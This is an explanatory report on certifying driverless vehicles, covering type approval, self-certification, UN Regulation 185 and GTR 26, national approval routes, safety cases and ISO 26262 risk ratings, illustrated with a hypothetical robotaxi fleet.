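# Certifying autonomous systems: type approval, safety standards, sandboxes and safety cases, and their use for AI models

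## What certification is, and what makes autonomous systems hard to certify

Certification is a formal statement, by a body entitled to make it, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Aircraft, boilers, food factories and electricians all need certificates. Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task, such as driving, without a person directing them from moment to moment. The usual ways of certifying machines suit them badly, so authorities that deal with driverless cars combine four methods: approval of a product type, conformity with technical standards, supervised trials under relaxed rules, and a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

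### What a certificate asserts

Most certification vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published jointly by two international standards bodies. In it, a requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a specification. A certificate therefore means only that someone checked a product against a written list of requirements and found that it met them. A dangerous product can be honestly certified if the list omits the danger.

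The weight of the statement depends on who makes it. ISO/IEC distinguish a first party (the maker or owner), a second party (someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer) and a third party, who is independent of the maker and has no user interest. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as the first party. In this vocabulary only a third party certifies, while a maker who vouches for its own product issues a "declaration". American vehicle law, however, has manufacturers "certify" their own cars.

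A certificate has legal force only where a law or contract gives it that force. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the ISO/IEC wording, notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. For vehicles in the European Union, the force comes from Regulation 2018/858, which governs both the approval of new vehicles and their placing on the market, according to the European Commission (2025). In the United States, it comes from U.S. Code's *49 USC 30115*, which requires the maker to certify each vehicle to the dealer at delivery and fix a permanent label to it. A person may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, that person has reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect.

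In the market a certificate spares the buyer an inspection that the buyer could not carry out anyway. ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence* cites an OECD figure that 80% of trade involves testing, calibration, inspection or certification. (The figure lumps the four together, so it says little about certification alone.)

### Four things to certify in a taxi fleet

Suppose a company wants to run 500 driverless taxis in one city. The cars drive at up to 60 km/h and stay off the road in snow. Each covers 100,000 km a year, so the fleet covers 50 million km a year. Nobody sits behind the wheel. Every car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active.

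Requirements could apply to four objects, including the product design and the maker's organisation. Requirements on the design concern whether a car built to it, with the specified sensors and software, drives safely within its limits. An authority cannot retrace every engineering decision, so it also examines the maker's safety management system, the organised procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk over the product's life.

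The operator's service is a separate matter from the vehicle's design, because a well-designed taxi is still dangerous with worn tyres and dirty sensors. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA and its partners for the British transport department, proposes that the operator justify its own deployment, covering the hazards of the particular route and how its workshops handle repairs. The report starts with low-speed vehicles and then considers how far its findings apply to faster ones. It allows one company to be both maker and operator, and predicts that this will be common at first.

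The last object of certification is a person's competence. For an ordinary taxi, the state approves the car and tests the driver in largely separate procedures. A driverless taxi has no licence holder, so most of what a driving test used to cover becomes part of assessing the product. New UN rules make this shift explicit by requiring the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Some people still need to show competence, including maintenance staff and the remote assistants who advise a car when its software cannot determine what to do next.

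Rule-makers are still deciding how to divide duties between the maker and the operator. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists European Commission proposals of 2 October 2026 that would split responsibilities for design and operation between the two. The proposals would also have authorities recognise one another's certificates for safety management systems.

### Hazard, risk and operating conditions

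A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Collision is the obvious one for a driverless taxi, but HORIBA MIRA also lists harm to passengers from hard braking, closing doors, electric shock, fire, and assaults or medical emergencies on board with no driver to help.

Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose a taxi fails to detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and injures someone this way once every 10 million km. A motorist who drives 10,000 km a year would take a thousand years to cover that distance, but the fleet covers it in about ten weeks and would injure five people a year.

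Operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other limits within which the system is designed to work. For the taxis, they include the 60 km/h ceiling and the absence of snow. These limits make the task small enough to assess, but they also require the car to detect when snow starts falling mid-journey and reach a safe place.

HORIBA MIRA adds a "target operating domain", the actual streets on which the cars will run. A system designed for "urban roads up to 60 km/h" may never have encountered a particular city's tram crossings. According to the report, a maker should not be allowed to test a system only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes. It also describes approvals to drive anywhere as impracticable for the foreseeable future, because roads vary too much for all the variations to be identified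 and tested.

### The methods and how they combine

In type approval, an authority approves a product design before sale, and the approval covers every unit built to that design. Countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement recognise approvals that other members grant under its regulations. Those regulations will include automated driving if the draft Regulation 185 takes effect.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks and acts afterwards. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), works this way. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not issue type approvals or certify vehicles. NHTSA can impose civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation.

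Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows a product meets the requirements of a law, standard or specification. Either the maker or an outside body can carry it out, using methods such as laboratory tests, inspections and audits. Type approval and self-certification both depend on this work, but differ in who decides that the product meets the requirements, and when.

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods, such as how to analyse the effects of a component failure. Many standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. The American Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, however, are binding, and the statute behind them requires each one to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms.

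A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on applying the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The argument distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test reports, because the maker has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram.

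A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial that an authority supervises and supports with guidance or relaxed rules. The taxi company might run twenty cars on a few streets for a year, with a safety driver in each. The trial would give the company data and the authority some experience, but it would not entitle anyone to sell the car.

A single approval can combine these methods. The taxi maker follows technical standards while designing the car, tests it (perhaps partly in a sandbox) and builds a safety case from the results. An assessor examines the case and audits the maker's safety management system. If the findings are satisfactory, the authority grants type approval; in the American system, the maker would certify the car itself at this point. HORIBA MIRA adds a second decision, deployment approval, before the approved vehicle can use public roads. The operator submits a safety case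 for the specific city and routes, and after launch the maker and operator both collect data to check the assumptions in their safety cases.

### Why fixed tests fall short

The older way to certify a car relies on fixed tests. An engineer brakes from a set speed on a set surface, measures the stopping distance and compares it with a limit. Such tests are cheap, repeatable and hard to dispute. They work because braking is a physical property that varies little between cars of the same type, and because a licensed driver decides when to brake.

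Some tests stop making sense when a car has no driver, even tests of its ordinary parts. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that reviewed 81 federal standards to establish how they apply to innovative designs, particularly those with an automated driving system (ADS). NHTSA (2020) had already restated its position that the standard test procedures govern the agency's own testing, so a manufacturer may certify a car whose design makes a test impossible to run. This removes an obstacle for the manufacturer, but the regulator then needs another way to check that the car complies.

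The larger difficulty is that there is no driver to fall back on. In a conventional car, a person handles situations the tests left out, such as a faded lane marking or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In the taxi, the ADS has to handle them, and a remote assistant can only partly replace a driver because connections fail. HORIBA MIRA would require the car to stay safe when wireless signals are lost or corrupted, and is wary of letting anyone steer it remotely.

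Learned components raise a different problem. An engineer can specify a brake completely by stating how much force it should produce for a given pressure on the pedal, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, so makers train that part of the system on examples. Assessors can still require measured performance, and HORIBA MIRA propose numerical requirements for how reliably the component classifies objects and how accurately it estimates their position and speed. They also propose audits of the training and test data and further tests in the full vehicle. These requirements are useful, but they are not a specification. A component that detects 99.9% of pedestrians may come with no description of the ones it misses, and they may have something in common, such as wheelchairs or dark raincoats.

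The open environment also makes autonomous systems hard to certify. If ten features of a street scene, such as the light, the road surface and the speed of oncoming traffic, could each take only five values, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different scenes. Testing them all on a track at one minute per scene, day and night, would take more than eighteen years, and real streets have more than ten features. Any test programme can therefore cover only a sample, and the maker has to justify how it chose that sample. If the list of tests is short and published, a maker can also tune the software to pass it.

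Finally, the software changes after sale. Type approval depends on every taxi produced being the same as the one the assessor examined. An update can make the whole fleet differ from that taxi overnight, and a change that improves driving in most situations may make it worse in another.

Regulators have responded by relying less on track tests and more on the maker's reasoning and conduct. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the UN rules said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "organizing mechanism".

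### Where the safety case comes from

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965, the year of the act that still governs nuclear site licences. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990. British railways adopted them too, and from 1996 a defence standard made them an essential part of military procurement (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*). Accidents drove much of this change. Companies had followed detailed design rules without asking what else could go wrong, and regulators began to set goals and leave companies to show that they had met them.

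The record since then is mixed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), written by the judge who led the review of the crash, describes how the military outsourced the document to the original manufacturers without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", but he recommended keeping the method, in a shorter form and with front-line operators and maintainers doing much of the work.

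Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The best reason to use them for driverless cars is probably that fixed tests leave so much unexamined. This is an argument from necessity, and it puts a heavy burden on whoever reviews the safety case. But according to Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told the inquiry into Britain's Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

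## Choosing the route to approval

The taxi maker must first choose where to launch, because the country determines who judges the car's safety and whether they do so before or after it goes on the road. In the European Union, an authority judges the car before it can be sold. In the United States, the maker certifies its own car and then deals with the states, which control access to their roads. Britain is setting up separate permissions for the car and its operator, and China uses national and city pilot programs. Governments have also negotiated two UN rules to give these markets a common set of technical requirements.

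### One set of requirements under two agreements

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval, and GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, both have the same technical requirements.

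The vote was enough to establish GTR 26, but Regulation 185 is not in force as of December 2026, so no authority can issue certificates under it yet. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027. (UN News had reported in June that this would take roughly one month.) A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not yet apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

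The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It applies only to the ADS, so the taxi's brakes, lamps and seat belts still need approval under other rules. Many of those rules were written for vehicles with a driver at the controls. UN News reported that the forum amended roughly 90 of them at the same session so that they also work for vehicles without traditional driver controls.

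### From application to certificate

Under Regulation 185, the maker seeks approval from the approval authority of a country that applies the regulation. The application describes the ADS, its operating conditions and its features, which are the driving functions it offers. Autocrypt explains that the rules treat a feature differently depending on whether it needs a person ready to take over. Nobody in the taxi can take over, so after a serious failure the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

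The authority, or an assessor working for it, audits the maker's safety management system. At the taxi company, an auditor might trace one report from a remote assistant about a missed stop sign and check who read it, who could have halted the fleet and how long the decision took. A company with good procedures can still build a poor product, so the audit is not enough on its own.

The maker therefore also submits a safety case for the driving itself. It covers nominal situations such as ordinary traffic, critical ones such as a child running into the road, and failures such as a dead sensor. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the final changes to the global text, which require the maker to describe how a feature responds to failures. The feature might fall back on a second, differently designed system or switch off some automated functions.

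Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions on a city street. The authority therefore needs to know whether the simulator is credible. The same late changes require makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Suppose the taxi maker's simulator assumes that 0.3 seconds pass between detecting a pedestrian and braking, but the real car takes 0.5 seconds. At 60 km/h, the car travels another 3.3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds, so any simulated near miss with a margin smaller than 3.3 metres might be a collision on the road.

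Confirmatory tests can expose such a gap. Sidley notes that, under the draft, the authority may require demonstrations, further audits or additional tests. It might pick thirty scenes from the maker's simulations and rerun them on a track. The reruns would mainly check the simulator, and a clear mismatch between the track and simulation results would undermine all the evidence that came from it. Thirty passes would provide little direct evidence about the thousands of scenes left out.

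If the findings satisfy the authority, it grants the approval. The maker must then monitor its taxis and report safety data, and each taxi must carry a recorder for safety-relevant events.

Some of this procedure is still unsettled. In September 2026 British officials compared the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They found requirements that no provision tells the authority how to assess, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. They asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. This matters to makers because two authorities could fill the same gap differently.

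British officials have also explored approving the ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. One audit of a supplier's ADS could then serve several vehicle models. But the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, legal responsibility could become unclear, and some requirements are hard to divide between the ADS and the vehicle because the ADS depends on the vehicle's brakes and sensors. The paper favours shared requirements for safety management and validating the ADS in the actual vehicle.

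The working group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with draft proposals by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The required safety level

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the central principle that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft that went out for comment in January 2026 added the specific requirements that the ADS comply with traffic rules and that its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", as quoted in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association.

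The comparison sets a higher standard than the average driver would, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it does not set a number. One company might model how quickly an attentive person would react in a given scene, another might compare crash rates with those of selected human drivers, and each could argue that its method fits the phrase.

A guidance and interpretation document accompanying both UN rules is meant to help with such questions. It covers the process from application to monitoring after deployment. The working party responsible for automated vehicles submitted it on 13 November 2026 for the forum's session the following week (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An earlier version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, set the regulatory text in a table beside explanations and examples.

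The guidance leaves the choice of safety level to the maker. A drafting proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under the proposal, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and allow for national differences. They may combine approaches, and no approach is presumed better than another. This is sensible while research on human benchmarks is unfinished, but the authority must then decide whether a particular maker's benchmark is demanding enough.

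### What the two agreements offer

The main attraction of Regulation 185 is mutual recognition. If the Dutch authority approves the taxi, Japan and Britain must accept the certificate without repeating the assessment, provided they apply the regulation. The European Commission credits this system with letting the EU replace more than 50 of its own vehicle directives with UN regulations.

Recognising another authority's approval is straightforward for a headlamp, because two competent laboratories will measure much the same brightness, but two authorities reading the same safety case may disagree. The Japanese authority would have to trust Dutch reviewers' judgement of an argument it might have rejected, and makers would have an incentive to apply wherever reviewers were least demanding. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Swiss representative asked in January 2026 whether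 a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also cover authorities that only receive a certificate, and the British representative replied that it covered only those granting one. The November guidance should reduce the differences between authorities, since it is partly meant to harmonise how they and inspection bodies apply the rules.

Recognition also stops at the vehicle. A Dutch certificate would not entitle anybody to run a taxi service in Tokyo.

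Members of the 1998 agreement agree on technical requirements, and each then decides how to put them into national law. The agreement creates no certificates for members to recognise. NHTSA explains that every signatory is expected to start a process for adopting part or all of a global regulation. A country that concludes it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. This arrangement suits the United States and Canada, where makers certify their own vehicles, because neither has to create an approval authority. Similarly, one paragraph of GTR 26 had referred to an approval authority or its technical service, but the final text refers only to the assessment.

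The disadvantage is that a company gains no automatic access to other markets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would like some reciprocity between the two groups of countries. It suggests that NHTSA could carry out a threshold assessment, perhaps through its existing consumer rating programme for new cars, and that authorities abroad might then accept the result.

### The European Union: approval in limited numbers

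EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. The maker applies to the authority of one member state, which checks the system against technical specifications, either directly or through an assessor. According to the regulation's preamble (EUR-Lex), automated driving systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. The maker must also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

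Approvals under this scheme cover at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the Union. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The Commission described this as a start, which suggests that other uses will follow, and Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026) reported in June that the EU wanted to speed things up. For now, the taxi maker could register its 500 cars and supply two more cities of the same size in the same year, but a fourth city would have to wait until the next.

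The March amendment also requires the maker to ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that its suppliers and service providers meet the relevant safety management requirements. The maker could therefore be responsible for an outside firm that cleans the taxis' sensors.

EU approval covers the vehicle, while member states still regulate traffic and local transport services. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor and approval of the area where the vehicles will run. *Autonomous vehicles*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the national rules as a patchwork and reports that Italy has concentrated on regulated road trials without adopting a comprehensive framework. Because the rules vary by country, the maker should choose the city where its vehicles will run before it chooses an approval authority.

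### The United States: self-certification and state permits

A company can launch in the United States without federal approval of the ADS if the car meets existing safety standards. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. If a defect appears later, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. Self-certification is the quickest route and gives engineers the most freedom, but the first thorough outside review of the driving software may come after a crash.

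On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and driverless deployment. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the agency may extend the deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A binding federal duty to submit a safety case therefore looks some way off, even though the United States helped lead the work on GTR 26.

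State law fills part of the gap. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Texas long allowed driverless operation without a permit, but passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation for commercial services. Carmakers complain about this variation. Residents seem to like local control. In a December 2024 survey by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), 52% of adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles use local roads, and 21% did not.

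### Britain: separate permissions for the car and the service

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a step to ordinary vehicle approval. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must write safety principles for these decisions. The principles must aim for better road safety overall and for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", almost the same phrase as in the UN rules.

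A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. It must be of good repute and in good financial standing. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A separate permit for passenger services can replace ordinary taxi and bus licensing, but if the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent. The taxi company might hold all of these roles, but each has its own duties, and the company can lose one without losing the others. This is close to HORIBA MIRA's recommendation to make separate decisions on the vehicle and its deployment.

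In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring passenger pilots forward to spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a company planning in December 2026 can apply for a pilot permit but not yet for full authorisation.

### China: pilots first, detailed rules to follow

China requires government approval before a car goes on sale. But it belongs only to the 1998 agreement, so it does not have to accept foreign certificates. In November 2023 four ministries opened a national pilot for cars with automated driving. A carmaker applies together with the company that will use the vehicles, and the host city helps supervise. The industry ministry granted the first product permits in December 2025, to two models that still need a driver ready to take over. Driverless taxis run mainly under city rules, including those of Beijing and Shenzhen.

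In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that the country's forthcoming national regulation was based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case written for GTR 26 would therefore be useful in China but probably not sufficient. The taxi maker would also need a local partner and a willing city.

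### Arguments or fixed tests

People affected by these rules disagree about how much an approval should rest on the maker's argument and how much on fixed tests with a pass mark. Supporters of an outcome-based approach want the rule to state the required safety result and let the maker choose how to achieve and demonstrate it. The association of American state officials who register vehicles and license drivers takes this side in its comments on the global draft, preferring performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

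The carmakers also want performance-based rules and supported the vote for GTR 26, but they say the draft does not define performance in a way that anyone can measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the competent and careful driver is not the objective standard that American law requires, because the text defines neither the baseline nor how to demonstrate equivalence. It would prefer metrics based on specific scenarios. It also objects that much of the text regulates a company's internal processes, down to the qualifications of individual simulation staff, without specifying how much validation is enough.

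The association's argument that the ban on causing collisions is unachievable is less convincing. At 60 km/h, a car that needs half a second to react travels more than eight metres before it begins to brake, so it will hit a person who steps out five metres ahead. But few people would say the car's driving caused that collision, unless it should have slowed down earlier, and the draft itself acknowledges that causation is complex. The carmakers would prefer the standard of "unreasonable risk", which has no unit of measurement either.

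Consumer Reports agrees that a hypothetical human driver is an inadequate benchmark without objective criteria, but it wants NHTSA to assess safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so. Otherwise, it argues, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmakers reply that third-party review would still be subjective and that outside testers may lack the capacity to judge an ADS across the full range of situations. Reviewers do rely on judgement and may lack skills, but the maker's engineers also rely on judgement, and they have a commercial interest in the result.

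Fixed tests still work well in some settings, such as automated valet parking, for which EU rules list scenarios in detail. In one, the car must stop short of the smallest object it is required to detect, which testers place behind a curve, on ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios. Fixed tests are practical here because a car park is small, speeds are low and stopping is nearly always safe. These conditions probably help explain why the EU removed its volume cap for this use first.

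City driving has no comparable list, but some minimum tests would still be useful. In the Consumer Reports survey, 59% of adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that a driverless car can detect and respond to people and vehicles as well as a human, and another 20% somewhat supported it. The test would identify clearly unfit cars, but a car could pass and still behave badly at a tram crossing, so passing could be a minimum requirement in addition to the safety case.

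The disagreement is sharper over end-to-end systems, which use a single neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples) for the whole task, from sensor data to driving decisions. A Japanese paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps as advantages. The difficulties it lists are limited visibility into how the model decides, poor reproducibility, and trouble finding the root causes of accidents.

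These difficulties affect both sides of the dispute. A conventional safety case can argue that one component detects the pedestrian and another plans the stop, with evidence for each. With a single model, it may not be possible to divide the argument this way, so the case has to rely more on tests of the whole car. But if the car behaves differently when testers repeat a scene, a single pass is weaker evidence, and they would need to run each scene many times and report how often the car passes. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

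In an October 2026 presentation, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands instead proposed an "AI management system" covering a company's training data, model development, testing and change control. Authorities would then not need AI test procedures for particular products, and makers would not need new approval each time they updated a model. This would save both a great deal of work, but approval would depend even less on how the actual car behaves, which is what worries those who want tests.

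Eriksson (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Eriksson identifies three ways European regulators have responded to systems they cannot fully inspect. They limit the operating conditions, test the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining its components, and shift much of the checking to public roads and the period after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

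The description seems right, and it probably also fits Regulation 185, which relies heavily on in-service monitoring. A stricter approval might not avoid the problem, because no list of tests would resolve the uncertainty either. But an authority can control how many people bear the risk while it learns. The pedestrian-detection fault imagined earlier would injure 15 people a year in 1,500 taxis, and 1,000 a year in 100,000 taxis. On this view, the EU's production cap is a crude but useful safety measure, and Regulation 185, as a type approval, has no such cap.

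The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, fairly describes the new rules as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". Outcome-based approval is currently the only practicable kind for city driving, but its value depends on an independent reviewer who can reject a weak argument. Fixed tests should remain for tasks narrow enough that the situations they involve can be listed.

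### Comparing the routes

For one city and 500 cars, the existing EU scheme is large enough, and the maker gets an outside judgement before launch. The American route is faster for a company that can bear the responsibility alone. Regulation 185 will be most useful to a maker that wants to sell the same taxi in many countries. Whichever market comes first, it makes sense to organise the safety case around the UN requirements from the start, because the European and Chinese rules and the American guidance all draw on the same work or address similar topics.

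| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority of one member country; others that apply the regulation recognise its decision | Audit of safety management, safety case, credible test environments, confirmatory tests | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | In force from the end of January 2027 unless over one-fifth of members object |
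| GTR 26 | Whoever national law names, including the maker | The same technical requirements, as far as national law adopts them | Depends on national law | Established in June 2026; countries still have to adopt it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority of a member state; national rules govern operation | Documents, scenario tests and audit of safety management | Before sale | Open; 1,500 registrations per type per year, except for valet parking |
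| United States | The maker for the vehicle; states for access to roads | Compliance with federal standards, plus whatever a state requires | Maker before sale, state before operation where it requires a permit, NHTSA afterwards | Open; federal guidance on safety cases in preparation |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Transport secretary for the vehicle; separate licence or permit for the service | Ability to drive safely and legally; fitness of the companies | Before use, with continuing duties | Full system planned for the second half of 2027; pilots from spring 2026 |
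| China | Industry ministry for the product; other ministries and cities for road use | Product assessment and supervised pilot operation | Before sale and before road use | Pilots open; national rules build on the GTR draft |

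## Applying the safety standards

Whichever route the taxi maker takes, its engineers must decide how carefully to build each part and what to record as evidence. Approval rules leave much of this detail to technical standards, and no single standard covers a driverless car. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers harm caused by systems that work as designed. Newer documents cover machine-learned parts, the vehicle as a whole and the contents of the safety case.

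### ISO 26262: faults in electronics and software

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces the standard's definition of unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Because this definition is too vague to guide circuit design, the standard provides a rating scheme.

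Engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure to the situation from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that engineers can add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. A sum of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

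Suppose a corrupted signal makes a car brake at its maximum of 8 m/s² from 60 km/h, with nothing ahead and another car 15 metres behind. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 6 m/s², and hits the first car at a closing speed of about 47 km/h. Belted occupants would probably survive, some with severe injuries, so severity is S2. In a city, a car has another close behind it on nearly every trip, so exposure is E4.

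Controllability depends on who can still prevent the crash. In a conventional car, engineers might argue that the driver can usually override the false command by pressing the accelerator, and rate it C2. The taxi's passengers have no pedals, and a remote assistant cannot react within a second or two. Only the driver of the car behind could prevent the crash, and they would need a gap of about 31 metres to stop in time. Few city drivers leave that much, so the taxi is rated C3.

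| Unintended full braking at 60 km/h | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional car, driver can override | S2 | E4 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Driverless taxi, anti-lock brakes working | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Driverless taxi, wheels lock and the car slides out of its lane | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Companies normally keep such ratings confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives a full set for a truck that shields roadworks on German motorways. Its ratings for unintended full braking are also ASIL C with anti-lock brakes and ASIL D without. Those two ratings apply while a person drives the truck to the site, yet controllability is still C3, so the C2 for the conventional car may be optimistic. The missing driver probably matters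 more for slower faults, such as a gentle drift towards the kerb, which a person would correct without thinking.

Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general, since the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that other road users can often do little about a driverless car's error. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the rating may reflect only the reactions of the driver or other road users, so the maker has to count an empty road behind the taxi under exposure. When nearly every hazard is rated C3, controllability no longer distinguishes between them, and many of the taxi's functions end up at high integrity levels.

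The level determines how much work follows. The engineers set a safety goal, in this case that the taxi must not brake hard without reason, and every requirement, circuit and piece of software that serves the goal inherits its level. They may lower the level for two parts if either could meet the goal alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Schildbach gives the targets for random hardware faults as 100 per billion operating hours at ASIL C and 10 at ASIL D. At an average of 25 km/h, the fleet of 500 cars runs for a total of 2 million hours a year, so ASIL C would allow one needless emergency stop from failed hardware across the fleet every five years, and ASIL D one every fifty years.

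The standard sets no such target for software, because software does not fail at random. Its errors come from mistakes in the requirements or the code, and separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. The standard therefore relies on a disciplined development process.

ISO 26262 was developed around functions such as stability control, which can switch off after a fault because the driver keeps driving. A driverless taxi travelling at 60 km/h has no driver to take over, so its driving system cannot simply switch off. The second edition gives more attention to functions that must stay available, but its controllability scale still refers to a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's own fallback as well, in classes from T0 (a seamless handover to a fully redundant system)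 to T3 (no achievable fallback). For each kind of fault and set of conditions, the manufacturer would report how quickly the car reacts, where it stops, and a cautious statistical estimate of how often the manoeuvre succeeds.

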